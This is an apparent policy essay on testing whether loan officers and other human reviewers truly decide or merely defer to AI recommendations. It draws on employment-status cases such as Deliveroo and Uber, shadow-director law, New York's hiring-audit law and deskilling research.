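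A regulator could therefore use two thresholds. Suppose a lender proves departure if the whole 95% range for *S* lies below 0.5, and fails if the whole range lies above 0.8. Ash fails and Birch narrowly passes. For lenders in between, the regulator would look for other evidence that officers weigh the recommendations. These thresholds are policy choices, and a law on cancer treatment might justify stricter ones than one on store cards. Since the deployer has the burden of proof, an uncertain result counts against it. A lender with 300 applications a year could never collect enough blind cases, so it would have to record officers' first judgements routinely.

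The regulator needs more than one figure for a whole lender. Given the ICO's findings on rejected job applicants, it should calculate *S* separately for refusals. It should also look at individual officers, because if half always give way and half never do, the average is 0.5 even though no officer is close to that figure.

### Yes or no, or a matter of degree?

Many legal rights are all or nothing, such as an applicant's right to demand human intervention under Article 22, but a system's influence over decisions comes in degrees. Some researchers have tried to measure that influence. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) proposes a scale from 0 to 1 for the human's unique share in an outcome. This share is the proportion of the outcome's uncertainty that remains for someone who knows everything the automation did. A score of 0 means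 the human contributed nothing of their own.

This scale would not distinguish Ash from Birch if their officers overrode the same mix of approvals and refusals, because it compares the system's recommendations with the outcomes and leaves out what the officers would have decided alone. Scores on it may also fall as systems improve. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) concludes that people working with systems much more capable than themselves have little causal responsibility for the outcome, even when their formal role is major.

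British employment law gives some rights to workers and more to employees. As a similar compromise, a law on AI could impose light duties, such as checks for bias, on any system that changes a substantial share of outcomes, and stricter duties on systems that decide. The drawback is that this would add a second boundary to argue about. *F* − *G* estimates the share of outcomes that the system changed, which is 17% at Ash and 1% at Birch. That measure suits an influence test like Colorado's, while *S* suits a control test.

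### Persuasion and abdication

The switch fraction counts every change of mind the same way. Suppose an officer is inclined to approve a loan, sees the system's warning about an undisclosed debt, confirms the debt and refuses. A colleague with the same inclination sees the word "decline" and signs the refusal. Both add one switch to *S*, even though the system persuaded the first officer and the colleague left the decision to it. Ash could defend its 0.85 by arguing that its system gives excellent advice and its officers sensibly follow it.

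Proof of capacity and freedom would make that defence more believable. An officer with 30 seconds can't check a debt, and one who fears a bad appraisal has a reason to sign whether or not the debt exists. If Ash shows that its officers have 20 minutes, the full file and no reason to fear a bad appraisal, persuasion could plausibly explain the switches. If Ash can't show this, it fails the test, and the regulator doesn't need to work out what its officers were thinking.

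But people also defer for reasons that good working conditions don't remove. In *Taking advice*, Harvey and Fischer (1997) trained people to different levels on a judgement task, then offered them advice. Even experienced people took some advice from novices, apparently because they were reluctant to reject help completely. Everyone took more from advisers who were more experienced than they were, which looks like an attempt to judge better. The third motive in the paper's full title is sharing responsibility. An officer with plenty of time and a secure job may still sign because a bad loan will then be partly the system's fault.

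One way to detect this is to compare how officers respond to good and bad advice. An officer who has abdicated will accept both equally often. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, people who disagreed with the AI adopted its answer 34% of the time when it was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Berger and colleagues measure the gap with a score from signal detection theory:

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*M*)

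Here *H* is the rate of accepting right advice, *M* is the rate of accepting wrong advice, and *z* converts each rate into a position on the normal curve. The score is zero for someone who can't tell right advice from wrong. An *H* of 34% and an *M* of 20% give a score of about 0.43, and the physicians who consulted CORA scored about 0.74.

Lenders seldom know which recommendations were right, since nobody learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. They can instead test loan officers with planted errors, for example by feeding the system an income of $5,200 when the payslip in the file shows $52,000. Hsu and colleagues recommend occasional tests of this kind, in which the bank intercepts the wrong action before it takes effect. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) describes a theory by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven that meaningful human control requires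 a decision-making process that responds to reasons. Planted errors can test for this by showing whether an officer catches the wrong income or signs anyway.

Guo and colleagues distinguish relying on AI too much from relying on it in the wrong cases. If a system is far more accurate than the officers, accepting 85% of disputed recommendations might be the best overall rate, even if the officers choose badly which 15% to reject. This doesn't help Ash's case, because officers who adopt a general policy of deferring, however rational, have handed over the individual decisions. An officer's switch to the system's recommendation counts as persuasion only if it comes from considering the particular application.

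Some doubt would still remain. Planted errors test whether officers notice factual mistakes, but not whether they think for themselves about questions with no agreed answer, such as how much a bankruptcy after a medical emergency should count against someone. An officer may also try hard and still miss the error. The line between persuasion and suggestion isn't sharp either. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, explanations presented as text or a bar chart made people much more likely to switch, while other formats with the same content had no significant effect. If a lender proves capacity and freedom but has a high switch fraction and officers who catch only some of the planted errors, the regulator may be unable to tell why its officers switched. The lender would then lose under the presumption.

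## How could firms get round the test, and who would catch them?

Firms have responded to control tests in worker law by giving up some control, by moving it to another company, and by getting the law changed. Lenders and employers could do much the same with AI systems, and few outsiders would notice, because people refused a loan or a job rarely know a system was involved. When New York City let employers judge for themselves whether a law on hiring software applied to them, most of those who answered a survey said it did not.

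### Deliveroo's substitutes

In November 2016 a union asked the food delivery company Deliveroo to recognise it as the representative of riders in Camden and Kentish Town, in north London. Deliveroo refused, so the union applied to the Central Arbitration Committee. This public body can order an employer to bargain with a union, but only on behalf of people who legally count as workers. An employment tribunal had just found that Uber's drivers were workers.

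On May 11, 2017, shortly before the hearing, Deliveroo introduced a new contract. Riders could now send another courier in their place without asking, as Nicola Countouris recounts in Wolters Kluwer's *Not Delivering*. The company also dropped its ban on riders delivering for other companies and no longer required branded clothing or notice of termination, according to Clarkslegal's *Deliveroo*.

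The committee decided that the riders were not workers. It held that Deliveroo was allowed to make the change even if it did so to defeat the claim. It found that "a few, if that" used substitutes. One rider regularly passed jobs to someone else and kept 15% to 20% of the fee. Another had used a substitute once, in circumstances the committee found a little surprising, but it reasoned that even a staged substitution would show that riders were able to use substitutes.

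The UK Supreme Court unanimously upheld that decision in *Independent Workers Union of Great Britain v Central Arbitration Committee and another* (2023). The appeal was narrower than *Uber*, because the lower courts had allowed the union to argue only from the human right to join a trade union. But the judges still looked at how the work operated in practice. They called the right to send a substitute "virtually unfettered", and noted that Deliveroo did not police it or end riders' contracts for turning down too many orders. Deliveroo's lawyers, Lewis Silkin (2023), explain that the key question was whether the right was genuine, not how often riders used it.

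Deliveroo did give up control over several aspects of the service, as Mills & Reeve confirms, and a rider who can refuse orders and work for a competitor is freer than one who can't. But the right that decided the case made little difference to the company, because few riders wanted to use it. Countouris objects that the committee classified about 100 riders by what two of them had done, and compares this to concluding that everyone in a restaurant is vegetarian because a few people ordered vegetarian dishes. Earlier in 2023, the Dutch Supreme Court had held that Deliveroo's riders were employees despite similar clauses.

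Substitution has since become common, though not in the way the contract suggests. University of Birmingham's *Crackdown on ‘illegal work’* describes research which found that many migrants deliver food on someone else's account. Deliveroo responded by registering substitutes and checking their identity and right to work, Fortune (2024) reported. By June 2025 Uber Eats and Just Eat also checked registered substitutes' right to work, according to *Delivery firms to bolster rider security checks to stop illegal working*. These checks make the right to send a substitute less "unfettered", so a tribunal might now reach a different conclusion. A minister confirmed on November 25 that the government still regards many riders as self-employed (UK Parliament, *Delivery Services*, 2026).

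A loan officer's power to override an AI system resembles the Deliveroo riders' right to send a substitute. By the committee's reasoning, a genuine power would be enough, even if officers almost never used it. The three-part test for AI is stricter because the lender must also prove that officers depart from recommendations they disagree with. Deliveroo could reasonably reply that most riders never needed a substitute, and a lender could say the same about overrides. But blind review can show how often officers would have disagreed with the system, and no similar measurement was available for the riders.

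### Uber's app and Proposition 22

When California's ABC test became statute in January 2020, Uber changed its app there. Drivers could see the destination and an estimated fare before accepting a trip, and Uber stopped penalising them for declining. It also let some drivers set their own prices as a multiple of its standard fare, and later extended this across the state. These changes addressed several facts that had counted against Uber in Britain, where it hid destinations from drivers and fixed every fare.

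This did reduce control, but it helped only with condition A. In August 2020 a San Francisco judge ordered Uber and its competitor Lyft to stop classifying drivers as contractors, mainly because of condition B, since driving passengers was plainly part of their usual business. An appeals court upheld the order that October.

Uber, Lyft and several delivery companies had already turned to the voters, spending about $200 million to promote Proposition 22, which passed in November 2020 with almost 59% of the vote. It classifies app-based drivers as contractors if the company doesn't set their hours, require them to accept particular requests, or stop them from working elsewhere. In exchange, drivers get some benefits, including guaranteed minimum pay for time spent on trips but not for waiting. A few months later, in *Uber*, Lord Leggatt found that similar freedoms did not make drivers independent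 once they were working.

After Proposition 22 changed the legal test, Uber no longer needed to change how its drivers worked, and it took back some of the control it had given up. In 2021 it stopped letting drivers set prices and showed full trip details in advance only to those who accepted enough requests. The California Supreme Court upheld Proposition 22 in *Castellanos v. State of California* (2024), but it decided only whether voters could pass such a law when the state constitution gives the legislature power over compensation for injured workers. It did not consider who controlled the drivers.

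This history suggests that a regulator should not assume a lender that passes one audit will keep complying. The lender could give its officers more time and freedom while the regulator was watching, then take both away.

### Germany's delivery subcontractors

Lieferando, one of Germany's largest food delivery platforms, employed its riders directly for years. In July 2025 it said it would cut about 2,000 jobs and give more of its deliveries to subcontractors. Competitors such as Uber Eats and Wolt already used subcontractors. A subcontractor may still hire riders as employees, but it is a smaller company, which may be harder to sue and have less money to pay them.

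Legal responsibility moves to the subcontractor, but the platform can keep much of the practical control, since its app still takes the orders and organises deliveries. German unions want a law requiring platforms to employ riders themselves, like the one that has applied to slaughtering and meat processing since 2021. The EU's Platform Work Directive requires member states to protect people who work through intermediaries as well as those who contract with a platform directly, but Germany missed the deadline to put it into law.

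### How firms could disguise an AI system's control

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) criticises using the phrase "human in the loop" to make AI systems look safe without explaining what the human does. It notes that the EU's proposed AI liability rules, since withdrawn, excluded systems in which a human played a role, which gave firms a reason to claim that a human was involved. A control test would give no weight to that claim alone, so firms would have to change how people work or make the evidence look better.

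A manager could get round the test by setting a quota of overrides. Ash, the lender in the previous section, received 10,000 applications, and its officers gave way to the system in 85% of disagreements. If its managers ordered officers to overturn another 1,000 recommendations, and the officers picked the files at random, the follow rate would drop from 97% to 87%. The formula for the switch fraction would then give 0.35, low enough to pass the departure condition. But the officer and the system would have agreed on about 825 of those 1,000 files, so the true switch fraction would still be about 0.76.

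The formula fails here because it assumes that nobody rejects advice they agree with. A regulator could detect the override quota by giving a sample of the overturned files to officers who have not seen the system's recommendations. At Ash, those officers would agree with the system on nearly two-thirds of the files. The quota would also cost Ash money, because it would refuse good borrowers and approve bad ones. Ash might limit its losses by concentrating the overrides on very small loans, so a regulator should check which loans they affect.

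A lender could also replace its single recommendation with five separate scores, for income, debts, fraud and so on, and tell officers to weigh them together. It could then argue that no score decides anything. New York City's rules cover a tool if its output counts for more than any other criterion, so five equally weighted scores might all fall outside them. Under a control test, the regulator would compare officers' decisions with the result the scores imply together. It would also hide all five scores during blind review, because officers would be able to infer the result from the other four if only one were hidden. Ash's blind agreement rate might then be 96% instead of 80%, and its switch fraction would appear to be 0.25.

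Shortlists are harder to judge, because they can leave a human with a real choice among very few options. Suppose a hiring system selects three candidates from 400 applicants, and a manager interviews all three and often rejects the system's favourite. The manager decides among those three, but nobody has reviewed the other 397. If two of the three lack a licence the job requires, the manager has no real choice even among the three. The regulator would therefore have to treat shortlisting as a separate decision. An employer can't prove capacity if its managers never see the rejected applications, because the managers lack the information to form a judgement. If managers can see the whole pool but never look, the regulator could plant a strong application among the rejects and check whether anyone finds it.

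Using an outside vendor can divide responsibility, much as subcontracting does in food delivery. As with SCHUFA and the banks that used its scores, the vendor can say that it only supplies advice, and the lender can say that it cannot explain that advice. A lender could also hire a second company to review the recommendations, pay it by the file, and claim not to know how its staff work. The best answer is to put the burden of proof on the lender, so that it would lose if it could not obtain the records. The regulator would also read the review company's contract, since a penalty for slow decisions or frequent overrides would breach the freedom condition.

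None of the three conditions would stop firms from getting the law rewritten, as Uber did. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that industry lobbying influenced which hiring tools New York City's law covers.

### The employer's power to set the default

Davidov argues that misclassification persists because the firm's label applies until someone successfully challenges it in court. The legal tests are vague, and the firm usually understands them better than the worker does. Workers who suspect that their label is wrong may be unable to afford a lawyer, or may fear that future employers will see them as troublemakers. Firms offer many workers the contract on a take-it-or-leave-it basis. Together, these problems let the firm set what Davidov calls the "default legal status".

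The article cites a 2015 survey of about 36,000 people in the 28 countries then in the EU. The survey suggested that 32% of self-employed people without staff were misclassified and another 15% were doubtful cases. The researchers used simple criteria, such as having only one client, so the 32% might not all win in court.

According to Davidov, clearer tests would not solve the problem. If the law made everyone who worked 20 hours a week an employee, firms would offer 19. A presumption of employment has little effect either, because the worker still has to sue and the presumption changes the result only in close cases. Even a worker who wins may have to start again if the firm adjusts its business model. Davidov cites Deliveroo's new contract as an example of a firm making changes during litigation.

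Davidov therefore proposes reversing the default, so that a firm would have to treat anyone it hired as an employee unless a government AI system authorised it to treat them as a contractor. The firm would answer questions about the work, and the system would predict how a court would classify the person. If the predicted probability of contractor status was at least 51%, the system would grant permission immediately. The worker would receive the firm's answers and could confidentially request a new assessment at any time. Either side could still go to court, where the judge would ignore the prediction. One-off jobs, such as a plumber's visit, could be exempt.

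The proposal's main advantage is that inspectors could easily check whether a firm had applied for permission. Davidov thinks many employers misclassify people because they don't know the law or because its vagueness lets them believe they are doing nothing wrong. An official refusal would remove that excuse. For employers who break the law deliberately, the proposal also includes large penalties for lying or failing to apply.

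The system would still depend on facts supplied by the firm, and Davidov expects that most workers would not challenge them. A firm could also change its answers until it got permission. AI trained on past cases might misclassify new kinds of work, and real contractors might lose business in borderline cases. Davidov considers these drawbacks acceptable because courts would still make the final decision, and notes that one prediction system matched more than 90% of Canadian rulings. But researchers tested that system on facts that judges had established after hearing evidence. It would probably be less accurate with only the employer's account.

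### Reversing the default for AI

A deployer has similar power to label its system "advisory", and rejected applicants are less able than workers to challenge that label. An applicant who doesn't know the system exists can't suspect that the lender has mislabelled it. Suing over one refused loan would also rarely be worth the cost.

If Davidov's idea were applied to AI, a lender would have to treat its system as the decision-maker until a regulator accepted evidence that its officers decided. Until then, applicants would have all the legal rights that come with automated decisions. AI could not assess the lender's evidence by predicting court rulings, as Davidov suggests for workers, because there are hardly any rulings to train it on. But human officials could probably assess it. Davidov rejects human assessment for workers because there are too many contracts, whereas one filing from a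 lender could cover thousands of loan decisions.

The lender would still supply the facts. Applicants could not correct them, but the lender's loan officers could, because they know how long they spend on a file and what happens when they disagree. The regulator could send these officers the lender's answers and let them respond confidentially, much as Davidov would let workers do. Some reviewers are willing to speak, since former naviHealth employees told journalists about the pressure to follow its algorithm. Others may stay silent because they fear losing their jobs or prefer a routine of only having to sign.

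### When New York's employers classified themselves

New York City's Local Law 144 leaves the default with employers, who decide for themselves whether their hiring tools need a published bias audit.

*Null Compliance* (2024) reports a study from the autumn of 2023, a few months after the law took effect, in which 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about a tool. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had published an audit. The researchers also emailed employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them.

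Many of the employers that published no audit may not have needed to. Some use no such tool, and the law firm Fisher Phillips notes that the law does not cover employers whose managers play the predominant role in decisions. One company said it used these tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. Outsiders can't distinguish an employer with nothing to report from one that is ignoring the law, which the study calls "null compliance". About 5% of the employers had published an audit, but nobody knows how many should have. The sample came largely from employers that hire Cornell University students, so it may not represent other parts of the job market.

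A longer search by Gerchick and colleagues, which ran until November 2024, found only 44 reports, covering 116 audits. It found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. More than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry estimate. Some of that software falls outside the law, and some of the companies don't hire in New York, but those exceptions seem unlikely to explain the whole difference.

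The published results were also unusually favourable. An impact ratio is the rate at which a tool selects one group divided by the highest rate for any group, and a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination. *Null Compliance* found only nine ratios below 0.8 among 386. Auditors told researchers in a related study that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Employers had a financial reason to withhold unfavourable audits, because the fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, while such an audit could help an applicant win much more in a discrimination case.

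The city relied on complaints to find violations, but applicants could seldom know they had anything to complain about. In December 2025 the state comptroller, New York's chief auditor, called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits. The state auditors also called the city's hotline to ask about hiring tools, and 75% of these test calls never reached the responsible department.

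Even a perfect review of those 32 companies would have missed employers that had wrongly decided the law did not apply to them, because those employers would have published nothing to review. After the comptroller's report, the city agreed to interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate, which could help it learn how employers actually use the software.

### Who could enforce a control test?

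| Remedy | Who has to act first | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private lawsuits | A rejected applicant | A court can order the deployer to hand over its records | Applicants seldom know that a system was involved |
| A presumption that the system decides | An applicant or a regulator | The side with the records has to prove its case | It has little effect until someone brings a case |
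| Regulators' audits | The regulator | They need no complaint | They require staff who know what to look for |
| Mandatory logs | The deployer | They preserve evidence from before any dispute | They record what reviewers did, not what they thought |

A lawsuit can move forward when applicants find clues that software rejected them. Derek Mobley says that employers using software from the company Workday rejected him for more than 100 jobs. One rejection arrived in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he applied. Mobley sued Workday for discrimination, and in 2024 a federal judge in California let part of the case proceed because the software, as Mobley described it, participated in deciding whom to reject. The judge did not decide whether his allegations were true.

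Local Law 144 gives applicants no right to sue. Fisher Phillips describes state bills that proposed one against the developers and vendors of hiring tools as well as employers. Group lawsuits might suit AI cases better than worker cases. Davidov thinks they do little against misclassification because courts usually have to examine each worker's situation separately. A lender normally puts all its applicants through the same process, so one set of records could cover everyone. In Britain, Law360's *UK Seeks To Make Worker Status Harder To Deny* predicts that the government's proposals on worker status will encourage group claims against gig economy companies too.

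Regulators' audits seem the most promising of these remedies, provided that deployers have to keep logs. The EU's AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months. To apply a control test, a regulator would also need to know when the officer opened the file, what they saw, and what they decided. The regulator would have to audit some deployers at random, including ones that say the test doesn't apply to them, to avoid repeating New York's mistake.

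Logs can also make the problem worse, because a manager who can see every officer's speed and overrides can pressure those who disagree with the system, as Uber pressured drivers over their acceptance rates. A law that requires logs could bar managers from using them to discipline individual officers for overriding the system, although lenders would still need some way to investigate fraud.

Firms have often warned that rules like these would be too expensive. In 2020 Uber and Lyft said that employing their drivers would mean higher fares and far fewer drivers, and they threatened to suspend service in California. Davidov acknowledges that firms might see pre-authorisation as a bureaucratic nightmare, though an online form with an immediate answer would reduce the burden. Employers that publish audits worry about giving evidence to people who might sue them, and credit agencies want to protect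 their methods. Confidential filings to a regulator would partly address both concerns, but the public would know less.

Reviewing a blind sample of 500 files adds 5% to the time officers spend on 10,000 applications. For Birch, the lender whose officers seldom disagreed with the system, getting a precise result would add more than 50%.

A lender could avoid that expense by admitting that its system decides and giving applicants the safeguards for automated decisions. Where the law lets a system decide, this might be cheaper than proving that officers do, especially if few applicants ask for a human review. A firm would not have this option where the law requires a human to decide, as the Platform Work Directive does for closing a worker's account.

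## Where does the comparison fail?

A law that requires a human to decide needs a reason for doing so, and employment law does not supply one. In *Uber*, Lord Leggatt looked past the contract because Parliament wanted to protect people who depend on an employer. The drivers Uber controlled were also the people the law protected. In a lender's office, an AI system's recommendations steer the loan officer, but a rule on automated decisions is meant to protect the applicant.

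An applicant can be as vulnerable as a driver, so a court could still reason from the rule's purpose, as the EU's Court of Justice did in *SCHUFA*. But the possible purposes lead to different tests. If legislators want accurate decisions, officers who defer to a more accurate system serve that purpose, and a high switch fraction is no cause for concern. If legislators want applicants to have someone who can weigh an unusual explanation, the same fraction is alarming. If they want people to remain able to run a bank without AI, the officers' skill matters more than any particular loan decision. A statute that limits delegation to AI should state its purpose, because judges can't safely guess it.

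Ji (2026) objects in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that research on human oversight usually focuses on the professional using the system. Ji thinks it matters more whether the person affected can understand, question and reshape the decision. A lender with careful officers could pass the control test and still send refusals that nobody can understand. Rights to an explanation and an appeal address that problem, and applicants would need them even if no lender used AI.

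### Who sets the cut-off?

Uber managed its drivers through an app, but nobody argued that the app was their employer. Similarly, if a lender's credit committee orders officers to refuse everyone who scores below 620, the officers lose much of their discretion to the committee, and it would be misleading to say they lose it to the software.

For many rules this makes no difference. Article 22 protects applicants when no human has really considered their case, and the committee members who chose the 620 cut-off never saw the file. They also chose only the cut-off, so if a vendor's model learned from past loans how to score people, nobody on the committee decided that this applicant should get 610.

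The difference matters more when someone has to pay compensation. In *Corporate Responsibility and Directors' Duties in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, Bell (2026), the Chief Justice of New South Wales, asks whether the company that provides an AI system, the company that uses it, or both would be liable for its influence on a board. Bell suggests that it may matter whether the user can modify the system and choose its data. A finding that "the system decides" should therefore mean only that the reviewer does not, and a lender should not be able to use it to blame its software.

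### People whom directors usually obey

An employer can dismiss a worker who refuses an order, but a credit-scoring system can't dismiss an officer who ignores its advice. It mostly influences officers by persuading them or by saving them the trouble of thinking. Managers can turn its advice into something like an order by punishing overrides, and the test's freedom condition covers that case. Employment law is less helpful when officers follow the advice even though nobody punishes overrides.

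Company law may be a closer model, because judges have had to decide when advice to a board amounts to control. Since 1917, British statutes have covered people who direct a company from outside its board, now called shadow directors. Section 251 of the Companies Act 2006 defines a shadow director as a person "in accordance with whose directions or instructions" the directors "are accustomed to act". A person does not become one merely because the directors act on advice that person gives "in a professional capacity". Similar exceptions cover people exercising statutory functions and guidance from ministers. For some purposes, the Act also exempts a parent company whose subsidiary follows its instructions.

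The judge in *In re Hydrodam (Corby) Limited* (1994) distinguished de facto directors, who openly act as directors without a valid appointment, from shadow directors, who don't claim to be directors. An advisory system resembles a shadow director, since someone else holds the office and signs.

The leading English case on shadow directors is *Secretary of State for Trade and Industry v Deverill and another*, a Court of Appeal decision from 2000 that lawyers usually call *Deverell*. According to Vistra's *The Deverell case*, the trial judge had looked for a board that did what the outsider told it and exercised "no substantial independent judgement". Lord Justice Morritt thought this too strict, because the law is meant to identify people, other than professional advisers, who have "real influence" over a company's affairs. Advice can count as a direction, because both are forms of guidance,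 and the label the parties use is only one factor. A board may have a shadow director even if its members think about each of that person's suggestions before usually adopting it.

The New South Wales Court of Appeal drew the line differently in *Buzzle v Apple* (2011), holding that Apple was not a shadow director of Buzzle. Apple had set conditions for consenting to a transaction critical to Buzzle, and Buzzle's directors felt they had "absolutely no choice" but to agree. Mondaq's *Not buzzing at shadows* (2011) explains that an outsider is a shadow director only if the board treats its wishes as a sufficient reason to act. If the directors weigh those wishes and conclude that complying is best for the company, they have made the decision. According to Bright Law's *Buzzle shadow director appeal dismissed*, the outsider must also have used its power to control the board, though it can still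 be a shadow director if the board sometimes disregards its advice.

A loan officer who confirms the system's warning about a debt before refusing the loan has made the decision under *Buzzle*. Under *Deverell*, the system might still have real influence if officers usually acted on such warnings. An officer who signs as soon as the screen shows "decline" has given up the decision under either case. The courts were interpreting slightly different statutes, since the Australian one refers to "instructions or wishes". Still, *Deverell* is closer to an influence test like Colorado's, and *Buzzle* is the better model for a rule that depends on whether a human decided.

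*Buzzle* is also harder to apply because it depends on the directors' reasons, though the evidence is sometimes plain. Solicitors Journal's *Cavendish IP Solutions v On and On Consultants* describes a company whose board never met or recorded a decision, and whose nominal director followed orders. Another man chose which creditors to pay and instructed the solicitors, and the court found that he was a shadow director.

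Most cases are less clear, and Witney (2016), in *Duties owed by shadow directors*, concludes that it is quite hard to become one. The outsider must control at least a "governing majority" of the board, and a bank can attach conditions to its support without becoming a shadow director. Judges have also disagreed about what shadow directors owe the company. A 2005 ruling held that they do not automatically owe the same duties of loyalty as its other directors, while a 2013 ruling held that they owe at least some duties in relation to the instructions they give. Parliament changed the rule in 2015, but Witney thinks the law is still far from clear. Company law deals with advice more directly than employment law does, but it does not offer a settled test.

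### Is an AI system a professional adviser?

A shadow director must be a person, so an AI system falls outside the definition before the exception for professional advice becomes relevant. The law treats companies as persons, but not software. Bell gives this as the short answer in Australia, and the British statute also uses the word "person". But Bell asks why a bot with real influence over a company should escape the standards the law sets for directors. One practical obstacle to applying those standards is that a bot has no legal personality, so it is unclear how a court could hold it to account.

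Even if legislators removed the requirement of personhood, the exception for advice given in a professional capacity would probably not cover a general-purpose model. Courts have applied it to professionals advising within their usual practice, such as solicitors, who have a recognised field and can lose the right to practise. A general-purpose model may do work that boards buy from lawyers and accountants, such as reviewing contracts or valuing a takeover target, but it comments on everything from executive pay to mergers and holds no professional licence.

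If a law firm uses the model, checks its draft and sends the advice in the firm's name, the firm is the adviser and should be able to rely on the exception. An exception for the model itself would bring back the problem of labels, because vendors could qualify by marketing their products as professional advisers.

Company law can also regulate a board's reliance on AI without treating the AI as a person, because directors have duties of their own. British directors must exercise independent judgement. Australian directors can delegate their powers only to persons, and when they rely on an expert's advice, the law presumes that this was reasonable only if they assessed the advice independently. Australia also has a defence for business judgements made in good faith. Bell thinks it extremely doubtful that a director who simply adopted a bot's recommendation could use this defence, since the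 director would not have made a judgement. On current authority, directors must prove that they meet the defence's conditions, much as a deployer would have to prove that its reviewers decide.

Directors who avoid AI may not be safe either. Bell cites Patrick O'Malley's suggestion that they may increasingly need the information AI provides to show that they informed themselves properly.

It would be unfair to hold loan officers to the same duty as directors. Directors can usually postpone a vote or ask for more information, but loan officers have to meet targets set by managers. The lender should remain responsible for giving its officers the chance to use their judgment.

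### When reviewers start to think like the system

A lender can look better on the control test as its staff become more dependent on the system. Ash, the invented lender that fails the test, has a follow rate of 97%, a blind agreement rate of 80% and a switch fraction of 0.85. Suppose five years of reading the system's recommendations lead its officers to agree with it in 96% of blind reviews. The switch fraction falls to 0.25, and Ash now has the same figures as Birch, the lender that passes. But Ash's officers have not become more independent, because they would now repeat many of the system's mistakes even if someone turned it off.

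*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* uses the term "mis-skilling" for learning distorted skills from faulty AI output. It distinguishes this from deskilling, which is losing an ability someone already had, and never-skilling, which is failing to develop one.

Deskilling can raise or lower the measure. If Ash's officers only become worse at reading files, they will agree less often with an accurate system in blind reviews. If their blind agreement rate fell to 70%, the switch fraction would rise to 0.9, which would be a correct warning. But the measure misleads when the officers' judgements become more like the system's, and deskilling could cause this too if officers who no longer read closely rely on the same few figures that the system weighs most heavily.

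The most discussed evidence of deskilling at work comes from colonoscopy. AI can highlight possible adenomas, growths that may become cancerous, while the doctor examines the bowel. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in one randomised trial this raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues published a study of experienced Polish doctors working without the AI. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of these unassisted procedures before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% afterwards.

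Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that the fall appeared in several centres and among most of the doctors, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They thought it showed "a genuine change in behavior". *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists the objections. Only 19 doctors took part, and the patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find. The study did not report how long the doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which is when they look for growths. Neither adenomas per colonoscopy nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. The study justifies testing doctors without AI, but it does not establish that AI made them worse.

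Controlled experiments have since produced stronger evidence of a short-term effect. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave participants 12 fraction problems and let some of the participants use GPT-5. They then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems. Participants who had been given the AI solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the others solved 74% and skipped 11%.

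The first experiment may have exaggerated the difference, because weak participants could use the AI to avoid being screened out. A second experiment, with 585 people in the analysis, screened everyone with a test before the AI was available. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. People who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers later solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. Since participants chose how to use the AI, asking for answers may not have caused this difference.

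These sessions lasted about 15 minutes, and participants faced no penalty for wrong answers, so the results may not apply to professionals. Other findings are mixed. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked for AI help with logic puzzles did worse once the help was removed, though weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study of high-school mathematics in which students given unrestricted AI later did worse without it, but a tutor designed to guide students largely avoided this harm. It also cites an experiment that detected no later loss of skill.

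None of these studies measured whether people's independent judgements came to resemble the AI's, so Ash's five-year drift is not an established effect, but regulators should check for it. They could use blind judgements from before the lender introduced the system as a baseline. Compared with the original 80%, a follow rate of 97% still gives a switch fraction of 0.85. This baseline becomes less useful as the applicants and the model change. Regulators could instead bring in reviewers who have never used the system, while such people can still be found.

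Planted errors help too, but only if they resemble the errors the system makes. An officer who catches a mistyped income may still have learned to undervalue self-employment income, as the system does.

### Boards, ministries and rival states

Some boards already use AI. In a 2025 PwC survey of 638 American directors, which Bell cites, 35% said their boards had incorporated AI into oversight. Lloyds Banking Group announced in April 2026 that it had deployed a specialist bot in its boardroom, mainly to help executives prepare for meetings.

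The switch fraction is almost useless for such a board. Suppose directors record their views on 12 major decisions before seeing an AI system's advice. They disagree with the advice on three, and it prevails on two of those. The switch fraction is 0.67, but with only three disagreements, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.09 to 0.99. More decisions would help little, because we could learn little about a merger, a dividend or the choice of a chief executive from an average over all of them.

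A court could still examine one decision closely. The judges in *Uber* and the shadow director cases looked at who set the terms, who gave instructions and what the people formally in charge did, without using switch fractions. For a board, the equivalent evidence would include the papers directors received, the time they had, the alternatives they discussed and whether anyone could safely object. This evidence would be more useful for judging the test's conditions of capacity and freedom than for measuring departure.

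However, someone would have to bring the case. Liquidators brought the claim in *Hydrodam*, and Buzzle was in liquidation when it sued Apple. When a company collapses, someone has a reason to sue and access to its records. If a board defers to an AI system and profits rise, the shareholders may have no complaint, and rivals and staff generally have no right to see the board's minutes.

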